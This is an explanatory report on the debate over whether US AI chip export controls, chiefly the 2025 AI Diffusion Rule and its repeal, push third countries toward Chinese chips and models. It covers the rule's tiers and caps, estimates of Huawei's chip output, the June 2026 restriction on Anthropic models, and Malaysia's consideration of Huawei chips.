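# The think tank debate over whether US export controls push third countries toward Chinese AI

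## What did the United States restrict, and what do analysts disagree about?

Export controls are government rules on what companies may sell abroad and to whom. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces them for goods that have both civilian and military uses. Since October 2022 those goods have included advanced AI chips, the processors used to train and run large AI models. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them. In January 2025 BIS extended the controls to the whole world and capped the number of chips that most countries could buy. Four months later, under a new president, it abandoned the plan before any company had to comply. By then American think tanks were arguing over whether such caps would push buyers toward Chinese suppliers, and they still are.

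### From China to the whole world

The official case for controls starts with what adversaries might do with large models. The Biden White House's fact sheet on the January rule, *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), warned that such models could help with weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber operations and mass surveillance. BIS gave the same reasons in the rule's preamble, available as FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), and added that a model trained on chemical or biological data could give non-experts the protocols and troubleshooting they need to make a weapon cheaply. Of the ingredients of such models, computing power, or compute, is the easiest for a government to restrict, because chips are physical objects, few companies make the best ones, and a leading model needs many thousands of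 them.

BIS started with China, cutting off exports of advanced chips in October 2022. A year later, it began requiring licences for exports to parts of the Middle East and Central Asia and a few countries elsewhere. Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam were among the countries affected. Lennart Heim of RAND, a research institute, described these steps in *AI Diffusion Export Controls*, a ChinaTalk podcast discussion of the 2025 rule. He explained that after the 2023 change, a firm such as Microsoft needed a licence for every shipment of chips to a data centre in the Emirates, but not for shipments to Malaysia.

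That gap mattered because a Chinese company can use a chip without bringing it into China. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis pointed out in the same discussion that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was already one of the largest customers for rented chips at American cloud companies. Malaysia was adding about three gigawatts of data centre capacity within a few years, much of it for Chinese firms. Patel compared that to Meta's entire worldwide capacity at the start of 2024. Chips were also being smuggled. Analysts use the word "diversion" both for controlled chips that pass through a third country (any country other than the United States and China) into Chinese hands and for chips that stay in the third country while Chinese firms use them over the internet, which is known as remote access. Jimmy Goodrich, a RAND consultant, argued that BIS could not check every data centre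 in the world without first knowing where the chips were, and that only a worldwide scheme would provide that information.

### How the AI Diffusion Rule worked

BIS published the scheme, formally the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, on 15 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Companies had until 15 May to comply. The rule sorted all countries into three groups. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, lists the 18 close allies that could go on buying freely: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. BIS would by default refuse any licence for Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The middle tier of about 150 countries included India,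 Israel, Singapore, Switzerland and the Gulf states, as well as members of NATO and the European Union such as Poland, Portugal and Greece.

BIS set the middle-tier limits in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Because few people outside the industry use TPP, analysts convert it into H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2024, which has a TPP of roughly 15,800. The routes by which chips could reach a middle-tier country are listed below in H100-equivalents.

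| Route | Limit in TPP | In H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, no licence | 26.9 million per buyer per year | about 1,700 |
| Ordinary licence | 790 million per country, 2025 to 2027 | about 50,000 |
| Ordinary licence, after assurances from the buyer's government | up to 1.58 billion per country | about 100,000 |
| National validated end user | 5.06 billion per company per country by 2027 | about 320,000 |
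| Universal validated end user | a share of the company's own total | depends on the company |

Small orders needed only a certificate from the buyer and a notice to BIS, and they did not count toward the country's cap. The Biden administration expected most orders, such as those from universities and hospitals, to qualify as small. A parent company could not get a larger allowance by ordering through subsidiaries, because the limit applied to the ultimate owner of the chips.

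Larger orders needed a licence. BIS would review these with a presumption of approval until the country had used up its 790 million TPP, and would then refuse them. This was a single allocation for the whole period through 2027, although chips shipped before 2025 did not count toward it. According to *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, the allocation would cover about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips or about 13,000 of the later GB300s. The fixed cap became tighter in relative terms over time because the leading companies install more computing power each year.

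A company that wanted more could apply to become a validated end user, which means that BIS approves it in advance to receive controlled chips if it accepts security and reporting conditions. Firms from anywhere outside the arms-embargoed group could seek the national version, which covered one country at a time. Their limit rose from about 40,000 H100-equivalents in early 2025 to 100,000 at the end of that year, 270,000 at the end of 2026 and 320,000 in 2027. Only companies based in the United States or one of the 18 allies could seek the universal version, which replaced shipment-by-shipment licensing with a single approval for data centres across the middle tier.

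A company with universal status had to keep at least 75% of its AI computing power in the top group of countries and could place no more than 7% in any single middle-tier country. An American company also had to keep at least 50% in the United States. An American cloud provider with the equivalent of a million H100s could therefore place up to 250,000 in the middle tier, with no more than 70,000 in any one country, such as Malaysia, and had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States. These shares were close to existing practice for the industry as a whole. CSIS, using SemiAnalysis data, estimated that more than half of AI data centre capacity was in the United States and more than three quarters was in the top group. But the limits constrained some firms, such as Oracle, whose planned $6.5 billion investment in Malaysia would probably have taken it over the 7% limit.

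Under the rule, a middle-tier country could have more than 50,000 chips, though discussions often treat that number as the maximum. BIS confirmed in its questions and answers on the rule, *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), that chips going to validated end users did not count against the country's allocation. The hypothetical provider above could have put more computing power into Malaysia than the national cap allowed everyone else. The cap chiefly restrained large-scale computing by companies without BIS's approval, including local companies that wanted to own their chips.

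Applicants for validated end user status had to meet the security standard that the US government sets for cloud services holding its most sensitive unclassified data, and account for their chips twice a year. National status also required an arrangement between the applicant's government and Washington. A validated end user had to show that it no longer depended on advanced chips or networking equipment from Chinese makers, so a Malaysian or Emirati firm could not use this status to acquire large numbers of American chips while also building on Chinese ones. CSIS noted that many middle-tier countries had bought Chinese networking equipment because it was cheap, and would find it expensive to remove.

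Some countries stood to be better off than under the existing controls. Buyers in the Gulf and Central Asia, who had needed a licence for any advanced chip, could now place small orders without one. Countries that had previously faced no restrictions and were building fast lost out, and CSIS expected Malaysia to suffer most.

The middle tier kept access to a good deal of AI technology. Validated end users could still rent out chips for running models and sell access to models through an application programming interface (API), the usual way for a business to send requests to a model that runs on someone else's chips. They needed permission to train the most advanced closed models in the middle tier or for customers from it. Gaming chips stayed uncontrolled because, as Heim explained to ChinaTalk, the middle tier faced controls only on chips for data centres. Nvidia's H20, a weaker data centre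 chip designed to fit under the 2023 thresholds and sell in China, also stayed uncontrolled. Washington did not require licences for H20 sales to China until April 2025. The rule also did not restrict open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

### Withdrawal, and a warning about Huawei

BIS announced the end of the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS said the requirements would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". It did not argue there that the caps would send customers to China. BIS also called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised something much simpler, according to the law firm Jenner & Block in *What's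 Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. BIS told its enforcement staff to ignore the rule, and in practice the controls of December 2024 applied again, as the law firm Miller & Chevalier explained in *Key Takeaways from BIS Announcements and Guidance*.

On the same day, BIS moved against the main Chinese alternative, the Ascend line of AI chips made by the telecommunications company Huawei. *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (BIS, 2025) names three of these chips, the 910B, 910C and 910D. BIS reasons that chips this advanced from a Chinese designer were probably designed with American software or made on equipment derived from American technology, so US export law covers them even if they never enter the United States. Their design and manufacture therefore probably required a BIS licence. If nobody obtained one, the chips are the product of a violation, and General Prohibition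 10 forbids anyone who knows of the violation to buy, sell, finance, service or use them. BIS listed prison, fines and loss of export privileges among the possible penalties, and exempted only those who obtain a chip to test what it can do.

BIS soon softened its wording. The first version of its press release said that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world violates US export controls. Akin Gump, in *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025), noted an updated release on 16 May, and in the version now on its website BIS warns only of "the risks of using" Chinese chips. The change is mostly in tone. The guidance still addresses companies both in the US and abroad, and Crowell & Moring, in *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule*, read it as effectively a prohibition for both. A data centre operator in a third country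 considering Ascend chips after May 2025 therefore had to weigh the risk of US penalties as well as price and performance.

Formal repeal took another eighteen months. BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In May the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that the AI Diffusion Rule "remains legally in effect", despite what BIS had told its staff. It also concluded in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) that the decision not to enforce the rule was itself a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress.

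The repeal came on 19 November 2026, in an interim rule that also restricts Chinese companies' remote access to American chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS removed most of the 2025 framework and restored the older licence requirements for the countries it had added in 2023. It kept the provision that applies US law to advanced chips made abroad with American technology, regardless of destination. BIS had cited that provision in the Ascend guidance, so the repeal did not affect this part of the argument against Huawei's chips.

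### Three questions in one dispute

Companies never had to comply with the caps, so nobody could observe how middle-tier countries would have behaved under them. Analysts at CSIS, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), RAND, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the Brookings Institution and the Institute for Progress (IFP) could therefore disagree about substitution and how to weigh it against diversion. Substitution means a third country choosing Chinese chips, cloud services or models over American ones. The dispute is easier to follow as three questions, because each needs its own kind of evidence.

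- **Will countries want to switch?** This is a matter of what governments and companies prefer. A government may resent an American cap and still want Nvidia's chips, or may buy Chinese technology on price with no cap in sight.
- **Can China supply them?** The answer depends largely on how many Ascend chips Huawei can make, and on how many remain once Chinese customers have taken theirs.
- **How much diversion would looser rules allow?** Here the evidence concerns smuggling, the renting of chips to Chinese firms, and the ability of BIS to detect either.

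If China has few chips to spare, the United States may lose goodwill in countries that want to switch, but not many chip sales, at least while the shortage lasts. If China has plenty, Washington might still accept losing some customers to keep American chips away from Chinese developers. How many it should be willing to lose depends on how much diversion the caps would prevent.

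## Why do some analysts expect controls to push countries toward China?

Eight days after BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, John Villasenor argued in Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025) that the rule's caps would weaken the American lead in AI. A company with universal validated end user status could place up to 25% of its AI computing power outside the top group of countries, and up to 7% in any one middle-tier country. Villasenor expected each company to concentrate on three middle-tier countries, which would use up most of the 25%. He expected large markets such as India and Brazil to come first and still run short, while most other countries would get little.

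Scarcity abroad would shrink the market for American chips. Villasenor thinks this matters because foreign sales fund investment at home, which produces the next generation of chips and draws founders and students to the United States. Countries short of chips would invest in supply chains outside US jurisdiction. Villasenor says Brazil, India, Israel and the United Arab Emirates could do this, and expects them to form closer technology ties with China as they do.

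Others made similar arguments that winter. Daniel Castro of ITIF, a Washington technology policy think tank, warned that countries told to choose between the two powers might pick the one that was not threatening to cut them off. The Wilson Center's *America’s AI Strategy* lists India, Indonesia, Brazil, Turkey, Saudi Arabia and Vietnam among the governments already hedging between Washington and Beijing, and predicts that China will offer such countries subsidised packages of digital infrastructure. It also criticises the exclusion of Israel and NATO members such as Poland from the top group. It recommends dropping the caps, keeping the licences and security conditions, and giving middle-tier countries a way to become trusted partners.

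### Would the caps have changed much?

Villasenor leaves out two ways middle-tier countries could get chips: small orders without a licence, and each country's own allocation of about 50,000 H100-equivalents. These were probably enough for many countries. The shortage would have mainly affected countries with large building plans, and CSIS counted only four middle-tier countries with more than a gigawatt of AI data centre capacity planned.

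Defenders of the rule also argued more broadly that the limits would have left the industry roughly where it was, because the top group already had over 75% of AI data centre capacity. Barath Harithas, who wrote the CSIS paper in February 2025, answered that this grossly understates the damage to countries whose capacity was about to grow. Malaysia had 100 megawatts of data centre capacity in 2023 and was heading for about 3.5 gigawatts by 2027. India had about 3 gigawatts planned, and the conglomerate Reliance had announced a $20–30 billion campus in Gujarat that would run on Nvidia's newest chips.

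Harithas is right about growth, but this supports Villasenor's conclusion less than it seems to. CSIS expected Australia and other allies to pick up projects meant for Southeast Asia. Those projects would still use American chips, so the market for US chips would shrink only if projects were cancelled. Some of Malaysia's growth was also what BIS wanted to stop. ByteDance alone was expected to lease 628 megawatts there by 2027, nearly a fifth of the projected total. India's data centres depended more on American cloud companies, which could have kept building under universal status.

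The argument is weakest in its last step, that countries short of US chips will turn to Chinese suppliers. Villasenor says that chip makers outside the United States would be happy to take the business, but he doesn't estimate how many chips China could export. Leaving US jurisdiction would also be hard for buyers, because under guidance that BIS issued in May 2025, Huawei's Ascend chips probably fall under US law wherever they are installed.

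### Slow drift instead of a sudden switch

Harithas accepts that Huawei could not replace Nvidia soon, because Huawei's chips were one to two generations behind and Chinese customers would buy most of them. In the short run, Harithas expects the rule to work much as intended. Middle-tier countries would use up their allocations and rent the rest of the computing power they need from American cloud companies. The longer they did so, the harder it would be to leave, since they would have to move their data, retrain staff and rebuild applications.

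Harithas reads the rule as an attempt to keep middle-tier countries' AI at least a generation behind the leading models. Few of these countries had a real prospect of building such models, but Harithas thinks their governments would resent being forbidden to try much more than they would mind being unlikely to succeed. They would comply in public but later look for ways to depend less on Washington.

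Harithas calls the likely result a "Third Way", in which a group of middle-tier countries would build their own AI systems, well short of the best American ones but good enough for most uses. They could design specialised chips for particular industrial tasks, or use RISC-V, an open standard for processor design that no government can easily withhold. Harithas concedes that most AI chips based on RISC-V are at an early stage. China set the precedent when it began its drive for self-sufficiency after Washington imposed sanctions on Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese telecommunications company, in 2019. Washington cut those companies off, whereas the middle tier would still receive chips, but Harithas argues that governments also judge their dependence by how the United States uses its economic power against close allies such as Canada.

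In this account, countries would turn to China mainly for its open-weight models. The rule controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted open ones, which gave developers in the middle tier a reason to publish their models' weights. Harithas doubts that they could train leading models this way, because they would have to rent the chips and a cloud company could not be sure beforehand that a customer would release the finished model. It would be easier to adapt an existing open model, and Chinese companies publish many of the best. This version of the argument does not depend on Huawei having chips to spare, because a firm in Jakarta can run a Chinese model on Nvidia hardware. The United States would also lose less, since it would still sell the chips and would lose only the customer for its models.

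Harithas gives three conditions for the policy to work. Complying with the rule must cost less than switching. Alternatives to American computing must remain too inefficient to serve even as a mid-range option. China's AI industry must develop more slowly than Washington expects. Washington has substantial control over only the first condition, and the design of the cap would have made that condition harder to meet each year.

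### Why a fixed cap tightens

BIS set the ordinary cap in total processing performance, so a country could buy fewer chips as each chip became more powerful. Harithas starts with a cap equal to 50,000 H100s, which would have cost roughly $1.25 billion. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on half as many chips, and those were slower than the H100. One Nvidia B200 has the computing power of about 2.3 H100s, so a country could buy about 22,000 of them. A GB300 counts as about 3.8 H100s, which lowers the number to about 13,000. For 2027, Harithas uses an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that AI hardware doubles in performance every 1.9 years. Two years of growth at that rate would lower the number to about 6,400.

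| Chip | Computing power of one chip, in H100s | Chips allowed under the cap | Cap as a share of a cluster of 100,000 such chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1 | 50,000 | 50% |
| B200 | 2.3 | about 22,000 | 22% |
| GB300 | 3.8 | about 13,000 | 13% |
| Typical chip of 2027 (projected) | 7.8 | about 6,400 | 6% |

The permitted computing power is the same in every row, so a country that had used its whole allocation could run the same calculations in 2027 as in 2025. But a company free to buy 100,000 of the newest chips in each generation would have gone from two times the country's computing power to about sixteen times.

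How much this matters depends on what the country wants to do. A government that hopes to train a leading model falls further behind every year, while a hospital network that runs an existing model may not notice. The constraint was also weaker for validated end users, whose limit was due to more than triple between the end of 2025 and 2027, faster than chips were improving. Harithas proposed revising the thresholds every year and creating an intermediate tier for countries with large investments at risk.

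Harithas also thought the Trump administration would more likely than not keep and expand the rule, but the administration withdrew it three months later. In September 2025 the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, said that American AI was still the default choice worldwide and that export controls had raised China's costs without reducing foreign demand for US systems (FDD 2025). But by then the remaining controls were aimed mostly at China, and most middle-tier countries could buy freely.

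### The order of June 2026

The argument about trust got its first real test on 12 June 2026, from a different kind of restriction. The Commerce Department ordered the American company Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including people inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the order was a letter requiring one named company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern, but that it understood officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

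The cutoff lasted less than three weeks. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), the US government let selected American companies and agencies use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the order on 30 June. Fable returned worldwide the next day, while Anthropic was still arranging wider access to Mythos. The European Union had obtained access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but lost it within days.

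The June order was in some ways harsher than the Diffusion Rule. It took effect at once and made no exception for allies, whereas the rule gave companies four months to prepare for its caps and exempted 18 allies from them. The order also concerned models, which a customer can replace far more easily than a data centre full of chips, so it bears more on Harithas's argument about open-weight models than on Villasenor's about chips.

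Many analysts thought the damage would outlast the order. Cameron Kerry was acting commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks exposed American surveillance of foreign internet traffic. In *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* (2026), he recalls that foreign customers began looking for alternatives to US technology, and that their distrust lasted even after the Obama administration reformed its intelligence rules. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economics think tank, told Axios (*Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry*, 2026) that customers now had no idea whether Washington would shut off future models, which was "a big advantage to open models".

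Analysts disagreed about who would benefit. James Lewis of CEPA, a transatlantic think tank, wrote that customers would not turn to Europe, which left "only one alternative supplier". Gordon (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* that the consultant Paul Triolo expected governments and companies to look at Chinese open models, but also at Mistral of France and Cohere of Canada. The founder of the Korean start-up Upstage called for self-reliance, and Japan suggested it might turn to OpenAI, another American company.

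China may not be a dependable alternative either. Jamison (2026), in *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, cites reports that Beijing was considering tighter controls on the export of its own best models. A country can keep a model it has downloaded, but it has no guarantee of getting the next one. After those reports, the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI still launched its open-weight Kimi K3 at a conference in Shanghai on 17 July. Lim and Wen (2026), in *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world*, report that President Xi Jinping promised AI as an "international public good" at the same event and launched an international organisation for AI cooperation.

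*What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026), a commentary for AI Frontiers, judged the immediate harm to be small. It correctly predicted that access would return, and noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which it considered comparable to Fable, had stayed available throughout. It argued that Europe still depended on American AI after the order but had a stronger reason to build its own.

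### Did anyone switch?

Use of Chinese models jumped in June on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models. In the last week of the month, its users sent 25 trillion tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) through Chinese models. That was more than double the figure at the end of May and 78% more than went through American models, Nikkei Asia reported in an article that KrASIA republished as *Chinese AI usage by US firms soared after Mythos restrictions*.

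The order is only one possible cause. Chinese models had already overtaken American ones on OpenRouter several times since February. Price explains much of this. Gordon gives $3.48 per million tokens of output for DeepSeek's V4 Pro, against $50 for Fable 5. A strong new Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, also came out the day after the order. Daily use of GLM-5.2 on Vercel, a platform for software developers, grew about 27-fold in the model's first full week, according to Quartz (2026). The order probably had some effect, since some developers told The Information that they had been hurt by building on Fable just before it became unavailable. Nobody has separated that effect from the effects of price and the new model.

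OpenRouter's customers are mostly engineers who can change models in minutes, so they switch faster than a typical company does. Ramp's data on its business customers' spending show that 6.1% of those buying AI in July paid for platforms that serve open models, up from 4.5% in January (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI still dominated.

Most of this evidence also concerns American companies, which the order was not meant to cut off. Only scattered cases concern third countries. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, count three releases as responses to the order: a model that Rio de Janeiro's city government built on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen, a model from the Japanese company Sakana, which advertised freedom from export controls, and GLM-5.2. Rio's model and GLM-5.2 appeared within two days of the order, so their developers must have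 built them earlier, and the order influenced at most their timing and marketing. Graylin and Rosenwasser also report that Singapore's national model and the Emirati model K2-Think now build on Qwen. Both countries were in the middle tier, and their choice fits Harithas's forecast of national systems on Chinese foundations, but they made it without the caps that were supposed to cause it.

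## Could Chinese suppliers have filled the gap?

Chinese companies could offer middle-tier countries both chips and models to replace American technology. The chips are scarce, though analysts disagree about how scarce. Many of the models are free to download and can run on American hardware, so their spread depends much less on Huawei's chip production.

### The case that China had too little to sell

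*Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (Heim, 2025), a RAND paper published the same week as the AI Diffusion Rule, describes compute as the leverage Washington hoped to use to shape where AI spreads. That leverage works only while buyers cannot get comparable chips elsewhere. In January 2025, both Heim and Jimmy Goodrich thought buyers could not.

In the ChinaTalk discussion of the rule, Goodrich said that China had one or perhaps two factories making advanced processors, and that they were two or three generations behind TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. He said China was only starting to produce high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI processor, and its chipmakers were struggling to fill domestic orders from Baidu and Tencent. He added that nobody had found a data centre outside China running on Chinese chips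 at scale, by which he meant 10,000 to 20,000 H100-equivalents.

Software was another obstacle. Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its chips, and would have to rework their code for Huawei's equivalent, MindSpore. Goodrich doubted that a company in Thailand would have the skills to do this. He expected buyers who wanted to avoid licences to choose Nvidia's uncontrolled H20, which is good at running existing models. In that case, Nvidia would have filled much of the gap itself.

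Heim searched a database of about 700 AI systems. Of the 260 whose hardware was recorded, only two had been trained on Huawei's Ascend chips. CSIS gives nearly the same count, two of 263, and adds that 31 Chinese organisations had used Nvidia hardware. It also cites the historian Chris Miller, who puts the speed of Huawei's 910B at 280 to 400 trillion operations per second, compared with 2,250 trillion for Nvidia's best chip.

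These counts are weak evidence of what a country would do once it had used up its cap. The database covers training, but Goodrich himself said that many national AI projects are mainly intended to run models. Most countries could also still buy Nvidia chips freely, so the counts show only that few developers chose Ascends when they had the alternative.

Heim thought the rule was most likely to fail if Washington assumed that China's weakness would last, and he wanted intelligence agencies to keep monitoring it. Goodrich thought that whether it lasted depended entirely on the separate controls on chipmaking equipment. In July 2025, Miller concluded in AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* that those controls had significantly slowed the growth of Chinese chipmaking.

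### How many chips can Huawei make?

Estimates of China's AI chip supply for 2025 differ by a factor of nine. In June 2025, the Commerce Department said that China would make 200,000 AI chips. *China's AI Chip Deficit* (December 2025), by Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, cites that number and an estimate of 300,000 to 400,000 from people familiar with Huawei's plans. The research firm SemiAnalysis thought the official number was far too low. Its September analysis, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), put Huawei's shipments at 507,000 in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. CSIS had used an older SemiAnalysis projection of 1.8 million.

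| Estimate | What it counts | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | AI chips made by China | 200,000 | – |
| SemiAnalysis, cited by CSIS | Ascends produced by the end of 2025 | 1.8 million | – |
| Patel and colleagues | Ascends shipped in 2025; possible output in 2026 without foreign memory | 805,000 | 250,000–300,000 |
| McGuire, median case | Huawei AI chips produced | 400,000 | 1 million |
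| McGuire, high case | Huawei AI chips produced | 800,000 | 2 million |

Part of the disagreement is about whether to count dies or finished chips. A die is the piece of silicon that does the calculating, and a finished chip also needs memory and packaging. Of the 805,000 chips in the SemiAnalysis estimate, 653,000 were 910Cs, which contain two dies each. If the rest contain one each, the total would use about 1.46 million dies.

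Taiwan's TSMC had made more than 2.9 million of those dies for Huawei, in violation of US export controls. In ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, Heim estimated that this supply was equivalent to roughly a million H100s, or twenty times the ordinary allocation of a middle-tier country. These dies count toward estimates of what Huawei can ship but not toward estimates of what Chinese factories can make.

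Limits on memory supply explain much of the rest. The projection that CSIS used dates from October 2024, two months before BIS tightened controls on HBM. Samsung rushed seven million stacks of HBM to China in the month before enforcement began. Patel and colleagues calculated that China had obtained 13 million stacks in all, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs, and would run out around the end of 2025. They expected China's own producer, CXMT, to make about two million stacks in 2026, which would limit Huawei to 250,000 to 300,000 chips unless it smuggled in more memory. They thought Huawei could make more than five million chips if memory were unlimited.

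McGuire compares total computing power instead of numbers of chips. In his high case, Huawei produces about 5% as much as Nvidia in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. In the median case, the figure starts below 3% and falls to 1%. The percentage falls even though Huawei's output grows fivefold over the period, because Nvidia is also making more chips and improving them faster. Nvidia's best chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's in late 2025, and McGuire expects the ratio to reach seventeen by the second half of 2027.

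The high case is a reasonable estimate for 2025, because it almost exactly matches what SemiAnalysis had published three months earlier. McGuire nevertheless presents it as double the highest public estimate for that year. He also attributes to SemiAnalysis an estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips in 2025, but its September analysis gives nearly that range for 2026. For 2026, even the median case assumes more than three times as many chips as SemiAnalysis thought possible without foreign memory.

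He also claims that Huawei would still have less than half of Nvidia's output if it increased production a hundredfold by 2027. The increase is from the 2025 level, so it means 40 to 80 million chips a year. A hundredfold increase on the 2027 forecast would bring Huawei level with Nvidia or put it ahead.

A middle-tier country needs to know whether Huawei can spare enough chips for that country's projects. McGuire cites a finding by DeepSeek's researchers that Huawei's 910C performs about 60% as well as Nvidia's H100. At that rate, a country that wanted another 50,000 H100s on top of its cap would need about 83,000 910Cs. That is a tenth of Huawei's shipments in 2025 and around 30% of what SemiAnalysis thought Huawei could make in 2026. Supplying several such countries would leave little for China. McGuire also says that the 35,000 Nvidia GB300s Washington planned to let the Emirates buy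 in 2025 had half the computing power of all the AI chips Huawei made in China that year.

Huawei could supply a project of a few thousand chips with less than 1% of its output. Goodrich anticipated this in January 2025, when he said China could have its own companies use more H20s and export a few Ascend chips for showcase projects abroad, so that it could claim the American rule was failing.

The shortage continued through 2026. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) says Huawei makes so few chips, compared with the American-led industry, that Chinese AI companies lack the compute to serve users worldwide. But it warns that Chinese chipmakers are exploiting a gap in the 2022 controls by adapting older lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. In November, Bresnick, Jacob Feldgoise and Hanna Dohmen wrote in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are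 serving Chinese AI models* (2026) that China still could not make enough advanced chips for its own companies.

Heim's warning still applies to the years after that. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a set of scenarios from December 2026, compares the computing power installed in the United States with all that Chinese firms can use, at home or abroad. In the scenarios where Washington enforces strict controls, the United States has 17 times as much in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly and five times as much if it grows quickly. Fast growth would give Huawei many more chips to sell, though Chinese companies might still want all of them.

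### Malaysia's two approaches to Huawei

Malaysia has come closest to a public purchase. In May 2025, days after BIS dropped the Diffusion Rule and warned companies about Ascend chips, the country's deputy communications minister announced a national AI system that would run on 3,000 of them. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, defended the repeal by citing the announcement as evidence that Chinese competition had arrived. But the deputy minister's office retracted her remarks almost immediately without explaining why, according to TNW's *Malaysia weighs Huawei chips for sovereign AI, Bloomberg reports*. The investment ministry then said the project was private and had no government backing.

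The announcement is poor evidence that caps drive countries to Huawei, because Malaysia could buy Nvidia chips without a licence at the time. The planning may have begun while Malaysia still expected a cap, which could have influenced the decision, but a cap would hardly have affected a project this small. Even if all 3,000 chips were 910Cs, they would have matched about 1,800 H100s. Under the rule, a single buyer could have imported about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence.

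Some Trump officials took the retraction as proof that the warning about Ascends had worked. Patel and colleagues likewise credit export controls with keeping Malaysia an Nvidia market. The investment ministry said only that Malaysia would comply with export controls and that it "reaffirms its sovereign right" to make its own policies. The timing suggests that the warning mattered. If it did, Sacks's argument is weaker, because Washington could discourage purchases from Huawei while keeping its limits on Nvidia chips.

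The idea returned sixteen months later, in September 2026. *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by the Deccan Chronicle, said the government was leaning toward Huawei for an AI programme worth 2 billion ringgit ($494 million). According to TNW, Malaysia was considering Huawei's 910C chip, while the newer 950 line was still in limited production. State-linked Telekom Malaysia had won a public tender to run the programme. It already used Huawei technology in its cloud, but its AI service ran on Nvidia chips. Nobody had signed a contract, and the government was discussing a second tender in which Nvidia could compete more directly.

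Huawei could probably supply a project of this size. At $25,000 per H100, the price implied by CSIS's figures, the whole budget would buy fewer than 20,000, and some of it would have to pay for buildings and power.

A shortage of American chips doesn't explain Malaysia's interest. US companies had built much of its fast-growing data centre industry, and the Diffusion Rule had been abandoned in practice for over a year. The programme is meant to keep government data, including military and intelligence material, inside the country. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim had complained in April about the Cloud Act, which lets American courts make US technology companies hand over data they hold abroad. A person familiar with the government's discussions told Bloomberg that the government regarded the choice as purely commercial. Either way, the case shows that a country with plenty of Nvidia chips may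 still consider Huawei. It gives some support to the "Third Way" argument that governments want to depend less on Washington, but not to the claim that chip caps drive them away.

American officials objected mainly to Huawei equipment handling intelligence, including secrets that other governments share with Malaysia. They were also frustrated that American firms had not had a fair chance in the tender. Even unlimited access to Nvidia chips would not settle Malaysia's worry about American courts, but a data centre under Malaysian control might, regardless of who made its chips.

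By September 2026, no foreign government had yet openly chosen Huawei's AI chips over American ones. Huawei was bidding to build data centres in Egypt, and Washington was putting together a rival offer. Demand was growing in China, and DeepSeek was planning a large order.

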